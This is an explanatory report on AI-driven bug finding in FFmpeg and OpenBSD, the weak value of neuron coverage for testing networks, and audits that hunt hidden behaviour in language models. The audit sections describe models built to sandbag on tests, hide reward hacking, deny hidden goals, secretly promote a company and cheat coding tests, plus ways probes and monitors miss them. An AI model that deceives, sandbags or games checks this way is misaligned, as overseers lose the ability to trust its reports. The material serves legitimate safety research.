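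AI agents found the flaw by reading FFmpeg's source code, forming hypotheses about possible errors, and running the program to check them. Several hundred runs over the code cost about $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities. This flaw was not among the most serious, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. According to a blog post by tosanjay, several other teams soon found the flaw with their own language-model tools, though a description of it was already public.

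### A flaw in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. When data packets go missing, the receiving computer can acknowledge the ranges of bytes that did arrive, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start.

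To cause the crash, a single acknowledgement must remove the only gap in the list and add a new one. Its start must therefore be no higher than the start of the gap, yet higher than the highest byte acknowledged so far. No ordinary number satisfies both conditions, but the positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, and OpenBSD compared them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If the start is about two billion away from the real data, both subtractions overflow and both checks pass. OpenBSD then tries to attach the new gap to a list entry it has just deleted, and crashes.

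Suppose the gap starts 1,000 bytes below the highest acknowledged byte. Only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible start values then satisfy both comparisons. A fuzzer that picked the value at random would succeed about once in 4.3 million attempts, and only after setting up a connection with exactly one gap. Ordinary acknowledgements can run each of the two branches separately, so edge coverage would not guide the fuzzer toward the rare values that run both together.

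Carlini and colleagues don't report how often fuzzers had run this code, so the case is weaker evidence than FFmpeg of the limits of coverage. syzbot has fuzzed OpenBSD, but it may never have sent such acknowledgements. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

A bug can also remain in a program after a fuzzer finds it. One of the libedit crashes in Shafique and colleagues' tests occurs when a command contains an unmatched quotation mark. Miller and colleagues had traced the same error in their 2020 tests, and it was still there in 2026.

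### How the cases were selected

Anthropic chose which of its model's findings to describe, but only from the flaws that developers had already patched. In April 2026, these were fewer than 1% of the total. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had disclosed to 680 open-source projects. It knew that 629 of these vulnerabilities had been patched.

A further bias is that any bug fuzzers had found and developers had fixed was gone before the model searched the code, including the 17 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in FFmpeg by May 2017. The remaining flaws were therefore ones that fuzzers had missed or developers had not fixed. These cases can show how a flaw escapes fuzzing, but not what share of flaws escapes or whether the model would have found the ones that fuzzers caught. A fair comparison would run both methods on one old version of a program with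 the same budget, then count the bugs each finds.

Carlini and colleagues also report a broader test that did not start from known successes. They ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, in about 8.5% of runs. On ten fully patched targets it reached the highest level, complete control over which code runs next. Continuous fuzzing had therefore left serious flaws in at least some of these projects. But they don't report how many different bugs caused the 595 crashes, and they didn't run a fuzzer on the same entry points with the same budget.

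## Neural network tests guided by neuron activations

Since 2017, software engineers have tried to test neural networks with the kind of feedback that grey-box fuzzers get from programs. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function to the total. The result is its activation. Programmers do not write a separate branch for each case a network handles, so edge coverage reveals little about it, and researchers record activations instead. They can compute the resulting measures without considering what a unit stands for, unlike probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one chosen property from the activations.

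### Neuron coverage

The simplest measure is neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input drives above a chosen threshold t:

```
neuron coverage = units with activation > t on at least one input / all units
```

Suppose a network has four units, the threshold is 0.5, and a tester runs two inputs:

| Unit | Activation on input 1 | Activation on input 2 | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
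| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | Yes |

Input 1 covers units 1 and 4, so coverage is 50%. Input 2 adds unit 2 and raises coverage to 75%, so a fuzzer guided by this measure would keep that input. The fuzzer would discard a third input whose only effect was to raise unit 3 to 0.45, although that would be the unit's highest activation so far.

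Coverage depends strongly on the threshold. The same two inputs cover all four units at a threshold of 0.25 but only two at 0.75. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on eight image networks, after scaling each layer's activations to between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0, sets of just 100 ordinary images covered 86% of units on average, so a threshold this low leaves a fuzzer little to discover. Average coverage fell to 23% at a threshold of 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75.

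Their printed formula counts a unit as covered only if its activation exceeds the threshold on every input, so only unit 1 would be covered in the example. The usual definition, as in *RobOT* (2021), requires this on at least one input.

### DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei, Cao and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage and a tool designed to increase it. The tool takes several networks trained for the same task, such as steering a car, and alters an image to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the images.

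AFL mutates inputs at random, whereas DeepXplore calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the networks' outputs and activations. These effects make up the gradient, which the tool uses to adjust the image towards both goals at once. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting or an object blocking part of the view.

DeepXplore's images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen images, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Retraining on the generated images improved accuracy by up to 3%. These figures do not isolate the value of coverage, because the tool was designed to increase coverage and find disagreements at the same time.

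*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a tool closer to AFL. It mutates inputs from a corpus and records the activations each one produces as a list of numbers. Activations vary continuously, so almost every input produces a new list, and keeping every input with a new list would mean keeping almost all of them. TensorFuzz therefore keeps an input only if its list is more than a set distance from every list already stored.

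Suppose TensorFuzz records two units, the minimum distance is 0.5, and the stored activations are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.8). It discards an input that gives (0.3, 0.4), because that is only 0.14 from the first stored pair. It keeps an input that gives (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.7 from the nearest pair. Comparing each input with a large corpus would be slow, so TensorFuzz finds the nearest stored activations approximately.

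TensorFuzz found numerical errors in trained networks, as well as inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself. It also made a character-level language model produce unwanted text.

### Early evidence against neuron coverage

Many tests that raised neuron coverage also searched directly for errors, so either the coverage or the search could explain their success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), by Li, Ma and colleagues, argued that the search was the more likely explanation. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs occurred throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, while natural inputs were very sparse. If errors are that widespread, reaching a new region does little to help a fuzzer find one.

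Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared DeepHunter, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage, with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient towards an error. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, and when researchers retrained networks on DeepHunter's inputs, higher coverage did not bring a matching improvement. An ordinary program has no comparable gradient leading to a crash, so there is a stronger alternative to coverage for testing neural networks than for testing ordinary software.

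Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately raising neuron coverage. They added a term to PGD and one other gradient attack that penalises uneven activations within a layer, which makes more units active. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each and calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three desirable properties: attack success, the spread of predictions and the naturalness of the images. This gave 64 correlations per property. For the first two, the correlations came from eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. For naturalness, the researchers used only four of the networks but two measures of how realistic the images were.

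| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| More even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last property got worse because some classes activate more units than others, so altering images to raise coverage pushed them towards those classes. In one test on handwritten digits, the original images were split equally among the ten digits, but the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8.

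The average attack succeeded 65% of the time without the added term and 35% with the term at its greatest weight. This decline is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because the same small changes to the image had to serve both the attack and the term, and an unrelated second goal might also have lowered the success rate. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation, not that neuron coverage is useless, but their results do show that it is a poor goal to maximise.

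### Measures based on ranges and distributions

Neuron coverage records only whether a unit passes a single threshold. In 2018, before most of this criticism appeared, Ma and colleagues had proposed finer measures. Three of them start from the range of activations each unit produced on the training data. Suppose a unit's range was 0 to 10:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. With k = 10, an activation of 3.4 covers the section from 3 to 4.
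- Boundary coverage counts whether the tests push the unit below 0 and whether they push it above 10.
- Strong activation coverage counts only values above 10.

Yuan, Pang and Wang went further in 2023 with neural coverage (NLC), which needs no thresholds or sections. It measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how strongly they vary together. For one unit, this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer of m units, NLC uses the covariance, which measures how two units vary together, for every pair of units. A unit paired with itself gives its variance:

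```
NLC of a layer = sum of |covariance of units i and j| over all i and j / m²
```

A network's NLC is the sum of the NLC values of its layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier measures at judging test suites and at guiding the search for new inputs.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage at all, because adding tests can lower it, which can't happen with edge coverage. Suppose a unit's activations on two inputs are +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did.

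Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring inputs that lower the value, but this makes the result depend on test order. If the inputs that give +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the variance ends at 62.5, whereas if +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues ran the same test sets in 20 random orders, the lowest NLC value was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total, which is summed over layers.

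Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared the measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and that a good measure must rank them that way. Kim and colleagues found that noisy copies of 100 random images could keep most of the original diversity, as measured by the distribution of activations. A measure that ranks the two sets differently is therefore not necessarily wrong, because what counts as diverse to a person may differ from what varies inside the network.

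### Erroneous and noisy inputs to language models

Most of these experiments used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The measures were neuron coverage, the three range-based measures, two versions of NLC, and causal coverage, which is the share of connections between units for which a statistical test detects an influence. The paper's introduction gives the totals as five models and four tasks, but its set-up section lists six of each. Four of the tasks involved classification, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The largest model had 7 billion parameters.

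The main experiment separates the effect of an error from the effect of merely unusual text. Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. The noisy copies contained changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The erroneous copies contained changes that altered the answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then measured how much each set added to the coverage of the original texts. For models that generate text one word or part of a word at a time, the gains included:

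| Measure | Gain from noisy copies (percentage points) | Gain from erroneous copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

According to the abstract, the erroneous copies added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, averaged over all measures and model types. The results section also gives 0.28%, and the rounded values in its table average 0.23 percentage points. The difference is small by any of these figures, and noise alone produced about 95% of the gain that erroneous copies did.

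The remaining difference is probably real for some measures. Over five runs with different samples, it was statistically significant for strong activation coverage and causal coverage with every type of model, but never for either version of NLC. But it is too small to help a tester much. A 22-point jump in boundary coverage shows that the new texts are unlike the training data, but the jump is almost as large when the model answers all of them correctly.

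A transformer calculates separate activations for each word or part of a word. Ren and colleagues averaged these over the whole text when they applied the measures, which may have hidden some differences. If one misspelt word in a text of 100 words makes a unit's activation jump, the average rises by only a hundredth of that jump.

### Varied and repetitive test sets

The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of altered copies made from a small sample, one as large as the original set and one larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. On the classification tasks, 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model gave this order, whereas random rankings would be expected to give it in five or six. Including the two text-generation tasks raises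 the total to 44 of 55, although the paper gives the denominator as 56.

A similar test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. Both results partly reflect the size of the test sets, because most of these measures can't fall when a set grows. Comparisons between sets of equal size are more informative, and in those the more varied set also usually had higher coverage.

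Most of the failures came from NLC and from low thresholds. In the first test, with a threshold of 0.25, BERT had 100% neuron coverage on all three sets, so the measure could not rank the sets.

The objection to Yuan and colleagues' comparison also applies here, because Ren and colleagues took their expected order from it. Even so, the results suggest a modest use for coverage. Someone who can label only a few thousand texts could use it to avoid choosing near-copies, without first deciding which differences matter.

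### Coverage as a guide to new inputs

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. It counted a new text as adversarial if the model's answer changed even though the mutation was meant to preserve the meaning. The guided versions kept non-adversarial texts for further mutation if they raised coverage, much as AFL does.

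| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Difference from random mutation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 |

The abstract reports an increase of 4.56%, and the introduction reports 3.35%. Only the abstract's figure matches the results, and it is a difference in percentage points. The combined version found 29% more adversarial texts than random mutation did, a larger gain than the abstract suggests. The gain of 15 texts from neuron coverage alone could easily be due to chance.

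Another reason the comparison may overstate the value of coverage is that the random version mutated only the original texts, while the guided versions also mutated texts they had already changed. Several changes in a row are more likely to alter the model's answer than one, regardless of why the fuzzer kept the intermediate texts. Comparing the guided versions with one that kept the same number of changed texts at random would show how much coverage itself contributed.

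Running time matters here, as it does when fuzzing software. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined version on classification tasks but give no time for random mutation. If the 265 seconds are extra time, random mutation could use them to try more texts. At its success rate of 15.89%, it would need to try about 2,870 more texts, or about 11 per second, to find another 456 adversarial ones. They do not report whether it could run that fast, so the experiment does not show whether guidance saves time.

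### Inactive units and unreached branches

One reason for these weak results is structural. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage with statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. A branch that the tests haven't reached contains code that has never run. In the nested "bad!" program, an input must pass the first three checks before it can trigger the crash, so each new branch brings the fuzzer closer to it.

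A dense network has no such hidden code, because every unit computes its activation on every input. An "uncovered" unit has only produced a low activation, which can still affect the answer. In the earlier example, unit 3 is uncovered with an activation of 0.3, but if the next layer gives it a weight of 5, it adds 1.5 to the total there. Unit 2 is covered with an activation of 0.6, but adds only 0.6 if its weight is 1.

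Driving unit 3 above the threshold therefore doesn't open up a previously unreachable part of the network, though it may produce a new combination of activations. Code coverage is an imperfect guide to bugs too, but a test must at least run the faulty code to expose a fault. A test doesn't have to push any unit above a threshold to expose a network's mistake, since the network can also make mistakes when every unit stays within its usual range.

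### Recognising a wrong answer

Even a good search needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is wrong, because a network usually returns a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. A model that calls a negative review positive, for example, still produces valid numbers. Some of the failures TensorFuzz found were easy to recognise. A calculation that ends in "not a number" is an error whatever the network is for, so a fuzzer can treat it like a crash.

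DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task to compare, so it misses any error that all of them make and takes a lot of computation when the networks are large. Ren and colleagues' fuzzer needs only one model, but it relies on its mutations preserving the input's meaning. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" can turn a complaint about a hotel into praise, so a model that changes its answer may be right.

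A search that rewards unusual activations can make this problem worse by producing inputs that have no correct answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many driving images generated by DeepXplore and a related tool had turned completely white but were still labelled with the original scene's steering angle.

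## Model audits with and without access to activations

Neuron coverage, which counts active units, is a poor guide to a network's mistakes, but activations can be used in other ways. Auditors looking for dangerous or hidden behaviour in a language model can train classifiers on its activations, search them for recognisable concepts, or study only the text the model writes. To compare these approaches, several research teams have planted a known behaviour in a model and measured which kinds of access helped others find it.

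### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take three terms from software testing and add two of their own:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words |
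| De facto white-box | Any internal analysis, run remotely so that the auditor can't copy the model |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning (further training on extra examples) |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

The distinction between grey-box and white-box access is unclear here too. Their definition counts activations as grey-box information, but their overview classifies every method that needs activations as white-box. The levels also describe what an auditor can obtain, not what the auditor understands. An auditor with full white-box access can still use activations without interpreting them, as a fuzzer uses its coverage map.

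They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without removing the flaw. Gradients make the search for failures more efficient. Attackers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an openly available model, then trying the results on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed, and training data can show where a problem began.

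Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's opinions. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to that claim. A successful classifier would not show that the model is sycophantic, though, because a model can represent a user's politics without adapting its answers to them.

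### Two auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded, but its summary omits each team's access, tools and data, so it doesn't show how much internal access contributed. One technique from the exercise, which needs no activations, is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training to keep a secret may apply only when the model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

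*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models built to look harmful, which the earlier game did not include. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger called Cedar and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, including the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and Cedar's outputs contained nothing suspicious.

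The probes gave high deception scores on Cedar across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them. The red team had taught two other models to use double negatives and repeat the answer options, and these harmless habits also set off the probes. The blue team could see the cause but had no way to correct for it.

The second phase allowed fine-tuning, and the blue team trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test that required tools, and the team had no time to set up training for that test. A later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. One harmless model also improved by 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. In the end, the team classified two of the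 five models correctly.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method in this game, and it needs deep access but no interpretation. The evidence is thin because it comes from one blue team and two sandbaggers in the final game. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

After the game, they tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which might disrupt sandbagging and raise the score. They call this "fuzzing", although it doesn't involve generating inputs. The best accuracy under noise was on average 9% above normal where a model was sandbagging and 4% above normal where it was not, a gap too small to detect sandbagging reliably.

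### Benchmarks that compare tools

Human teams are expensive and can play a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, in 56 versions of a language model. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours per run.

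| Extra tool | Uses internals | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor supplies (prefilling) | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used only the model's outputs, but each included a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Three of the five tools that used the model's internals examined a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of internal access, because it is partly between a broad search and a small sample.

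Results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest group, trained on example conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool of either sort beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

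Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An internal tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The adjustment for honesty made the audits worse because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

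Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues reached a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They tested three kinds of secret, each in a different model: the user's gender, an encoded instruction that the model followed, and a word that the model gave hints about. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, supplying the first words of the reply revealed the first two secrets more than 90% of the time. Internal tools helped less with these two, and almost no method revealed the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may then contain little trace of it.

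An earlier draft of the same study found internal tools far more effective on the secret word, but that draft's training data contained only the secret task, which left an unusually strong trace in the activations. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed most of the advantage. Planted behaviours can therefore make internal tools look better than they would be on behaviour a model acquired in ordinary training.

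### How a probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the steps for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks:

1. Collect example texts and label each one as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the texts through the language model and record the activations at one middle layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) produces a list of numbers.
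3. Find one weight for each position in the list, plus a constant, so that harmful texts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.
4. Choose a threshold on labelled texts that were not used for training.
5. Compute the score for each new text and act if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a token has only two activations, 2.0 and 1.0, and training produced the weights 0.8 and −0.5 and the constant −0.6. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts this into a probability of 62%. The simplest probes average the scores of all tokens.

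To build a probe, the auditor has to know which examples are harmful, but not how the model recognises them. A probe also adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations. The best Gemini probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that read every request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to that language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in Gemini.

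### Probes on new data

Kramár's team trained probes on short texts, and the simple ones failed on long texts. If 50 tokens of a 100-token message score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is 1.5. If those 50 tokens are in a 10,000-token document, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses them. Using the highest scores instead of the average helped with long texts, but nothing in the study did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe.

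The labels used to train deception probes can also be ambiguous. In honest examples, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe may learn to recognise what the model will say instead of what is true. This probably explains why the probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tended to rank answers the wrong way round on unfamiliar material. Their average AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.376 across four models, while guessing gives 0.5. In one set of tests, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero, while those trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained the information, but the labels from honest contexts alone had not isolated it.

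Other researchers also blame narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) restored scores of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles by varying the style of the training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single probe can cover every kind of deception. Their best general probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception afterwards would have improved it by 0.108. An auditor can achieve the larger gain only by knowing which type to expect.

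The largest attempt so far, *Telling FIBS* (2026), supports broader training. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 labelled conversations and trained probes to recognise statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They then monitored AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to do something the user had not requested. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

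The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps. At those thresholds, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began. But the language models could not read the agents' written reasoning, and some of the strongest commercial ones refused too many requests for a fair comparison.

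In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. Nobody could tell them apart from the words alone, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had tested lie detectors on models of this kind in *Did you lie?*, and according to Hollinsworth their probes were ineffective. The new probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight such models.

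However, a much simpler signal did just as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The median score over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. On these models, activations added little to the information that some ordinary interfaces provide.

The probes also missed a goal that was inactive. One model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but behaved normally towards users of the free version. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when it is addressing free users. An auditor who never triggers the condition that activates the goal would learn nothing from the probe.

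### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Each feature is an unnamed number, like an entry in a coverage map, until a person or a language model examines the texts that activate it most and writes a description.

An auditor can't read thousands of descriptions, so Cywiński's team ranked the features:

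```
score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens that activate the feature)
```

With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 1.4. A feature with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9, so the rarer feature ranks first.

These features give the auditor more information than a probe's score but less than an explanation. They can reveal a concept the auditor had not thought to label, which a probe can't do. But a feature's description is a guess based on examples, and it doesn't show how the model computes the feature or whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. To test for an effect, the auditor would have to change the feature and observe whether the behaviour changes.

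In the sandbagging study, researchers tried the features only after the game, when they knew the answers. A feature described as "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat, but its activation correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The original, harmless model had a prominent feature for refusing unethical requests during the same tests, although it refused nothing, and an auditor could easily have mistaken that feature for evidence of sandbagging.

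The features did help in one *AuditBench* case, raising detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. But two output-only tools found the bias in 15 of 16.

### Three views of internal access

An auditor can argue that outputs are enough because a model can do harm only through what it produces. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) comes close to this view, noting that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, that the same tests work on any kind of model, and that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. But it treats query access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when more is necessary. The benchmarks support relying on outputs, since output-only tools found the most planted behaviours. Cedar is the counterexample, because the tests accurately recorded its behaviour but that behaviour was misleading about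 its abilities.

The case for requiring mechanistic understanding is that it might let auditors rule faults out as well as find them. No finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who understood the model's computations could predict its behaviour for whole classes of input, and so provide evidence that a failure does not exist. None of the audits here achieved such an understanding, so they can't test that argument, but they do show that auditors can find hidden behaviour without it. However, audits of the hardest models in *AuditBench* succeeded 22% of the time on average, so finding nothing in such an audit gives little assurance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to extend a thorough analysis from simple tasks to large models.

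Supporters of the middle path can cite the two identical denials, where activations distinguished a lie from the truth even though no one had explained the mechanism. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every request. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) brings the approach closer to grey-box fuzzing by using an internal safety signal as feedback for a search in safety testing.

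A fuzzer uses coverage only to decide where to search, and a crash or sanitizer report then confirms the fault, so a misleading coverage signal wastes some runs. An auditor who treats a probe's score as the verdict has no such confirmation, and a misleading score can lead them to reject a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The Gemini system avoids part of this problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model that reads the text. In the sandbagging game, the blue team checked its probes by telling models to sandbag and seeing whether the scores rose. This exposed a faulty probe on Oak but didn't give the team enough confidence to rely on the probe that was right about Cedar.
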